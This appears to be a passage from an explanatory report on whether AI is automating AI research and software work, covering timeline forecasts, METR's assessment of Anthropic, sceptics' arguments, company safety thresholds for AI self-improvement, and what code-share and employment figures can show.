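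Better research taste in AI would weaken the argument that the rest of the job limits automation. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week coding and 20% designing and interpreting experiments. If AI makes the coding 5 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1.47, and if it makes both 5 times faster, the speed-up rises to 1.92. The formula also leaves out the computing time that well-chosen experiments would save.

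### The November forecasts

In the November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) mainly forecast a different milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company has one when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the best human researchers without any AI. All the forecasters expected this to happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

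The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's central estimates were that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8, if the causes multiply). In August, even the project's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

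They used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace may not last |
| Extend staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff may overestimate their gains |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI automates its research tasks | Late 2027 | The data covers one company |
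| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Uplift a year ago is uncertain |
| Keep only the project's model runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 | The model had thought that figure very unlikely |

Most of these dates fall in 2027, but the methods share much of their evidence, including METR's report and Anthropic's own data. If METR's estimate is wrong, several of the dates will be wrong too. If the acceleration is 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation puts AI's part at only about 1.2. METR also warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation.

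The forecasters published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warn that their modelling may contain errors. They couldn't reach a firm conclusion about why their earlier model had been so far off. Until they can, its February 2027 date deserves little weight.

Faster research might also run into other limits. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the possible feedback loop into three steps: more capable models supply more research labour, the extra labour increases total research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable models. He became much more confident in the first step. He thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would block the second step, though he thinks a shortage could still slow progress later. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration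 over the next year.

### What the sceptics expect

Anthropic published a chart showing how many of its research tasks have reached each level of automation. Narayanan welcomed the company's openness but argued that people were reading too much into the chart. He distinguishes between delegating a task, automating a task, automating a whole process and making faster progress, and says that none of these implies the next.

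For example, if an agent writes the booking company's refund rule and an engineer checks it, the company has delegated the task. If nobody needs to check the rule, the company has automated the task. If customers' complaints lead to a working new rule without any staff involvement, it has automated the process. Even then, the company has made progress only if the new rule serves its customers better.

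Narayanan's main evidence comes from software. He says many teams have roughly reached the point where AI writes nearly all their code, but they still need engineers. They release software moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He also mentions burnout and problems with code quality and maintenance. A year earlier, many people had expected that output would explode and engineers would become obsolete once AI wrote this much of the code.

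He expects people to keep the work that connects one task to the next, because it is hard to specify well enough to hand over. By the formula, the time spent on that work would limit the overall speedup however fast AI did everything else. This is a strong argument against expecting a sudden change when AI writes the last few percent of the code. It is weaker as a long-term forecast, since models are getting better at handling vague instructions, and work that nobody can specify today may be easy to delegate later.

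Kapoor, who wasn't surprised by the models' weak results on METR's judgement tasks, also said that a fuller understanding would take much more work, according to Newsroom America. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks without checkable answers to remain hard to establish. Without clear trends, it is hard to show whether models' judgement will improve quickly or slowly.

Naam reports that between June and October 2026, the 80% time horizon for work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's chart would predict. If that continues, forecasts based on benchmark tasks will overestimate automation by more each month. But four months is a short period, and the kinds of work employees gave the models may have changed as the models did.

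Even sceptics such as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the models' abilities do. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said people should take seriously the possibility of AI improving itself. He also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

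The two groups disagree partly because they are writing about different things. The AI Futures Project forecasts what AI could do inside a leading AI company, where engineers know the tools well and can quickly reorganise their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly write about the wider economy, which adapts more slowly. An AI company could reach the Automated Coder milestone while most other companies still employed as many engineers as before.

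They disagree about whether AI companies will keep needing people to direct the research. Records of how those people spend their time would help settle this. If the hours spent planning, checking and coordinating fall along with the hours spent coding, the bottleneck that the sceptics describe is disappearing.

### Coding results in company safety decisions

AI companies also track coding ability because a model that could do AI research might speed up the development of more dangerous models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, treats AI self-improvement as a separate category. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the "Critical" level if it can fully automate AI research,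 or if it makes a generation's worth of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

Low coding scores can help show that a model is below a dangerous level of capability, such as matching an experienced research engineer, as long as the evaluators gave it good tools and enough time. A model that regularly fails one-hour programming tasks is unlikely to match such an engineer. A high score can't show that a model has reached that level, because the engineer's job includes work that the test leaves out. Once models score near the maximum on a coding benchmark, it can no longer rule out the danger either, and the company needs harder tests or evidence from its own research.

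Anthropic's threshold is based on the pace of progress. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy has two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The first is that Anthropic sees, or expects to see, overall capabilities improve at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that automated research is plausibly the cause, rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

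A change of pace is closer to the actual danger than a coding score is, but companies can measure it only after it has lasted long enough to show up in several models. Coding tests and TasteVal can give an earlier but less certain warning. The threshold also depends on the baseline. If the best earlier rate on Anthropic's index was 10 points a year, the threshold would be 20, but it would be 28 if Anthropic chose a period with a rate of 14.

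Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold should come before the risk becomes high.

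### What code counts and job figures can show

If AI is taking over software work, the change should eventually appear in how teams produce code and how many people they employ. The most common measure is the share of code that AI writes, but this share can rise even if AI replaces no human work. Suppose an engineer writes 1,000 lines of code a month by hand, then starts using agents that add another 7,000. If she still writes her 1,000 lines, AI's share rises from zero to 87.5%.

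The share of code credited to AI also depends on how a company counts. An engineer might make every decision herself and give an agent exact instructions, yet the company would credit the code to AI. If she then rewrites half of it, some companies would still count all of it. A high share shows that engineers trust agents with much of the typing. To learn how much labour this saves, a company also has to record how people spend their time.

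Employment figures are closer to what most people care about, but they reflect both AI's effect on productivity and changes in demand for software. If each engineer becomes 1.47 times as productive and demand stays the same, a company needs 32% fewer engineers. If lower costs lead customers to order 47% more software, it needs as many as before. Stable employment therefore doesn't prove that AI has had little effect on the work, and a fall could also come from weak demand or high borrowing costs.

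Software is a useful test of whether capable AI leads to mass layoffs, because it has few regulatory barriers and its workers adopted AI early. In June, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, concluded from Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that the data still didn't support the idea that AI was causing mass unemployment. Some of that evidence concerns New York, which in March 2025 became the first US state to ask employers about AI in the notices they must file before large layoffs.

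These notices give a company's own explanation, which may not be accurate. Some employers may avoid blaming AI for fear of criticism, while others may blame it rather than admit that sales are poor. The notices also don't cover companies that stop hiring or don't replace people who leave, which could make it much harder for junior programmers to get a job even without any layoffs. Payroll data broken down by age and occupation would detect this better, especially when compared with data for similar jobs that use AI less.

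The evidence from 2026 counts against the idea that engineers lose their jobs as soon as AI can write most of the code. It is less informative about what would happen if AI could also plan, check and deliver the work, since few companies have had AI that could do all of this.

The booking company can use its own records to answer the narrower question of whether it still needs all its engineers. For six months, it could track how many customer requests each engineer completes, how the engineers divide their time and how many requests are still waiting. If completed requests per engineer and new requests both rose by 40%, the company would still need all its engineers, even though AI had taken over much of their coding. If new requests stayed level and the backlog disappeared, it could either reduce the team or build more ambitious software.
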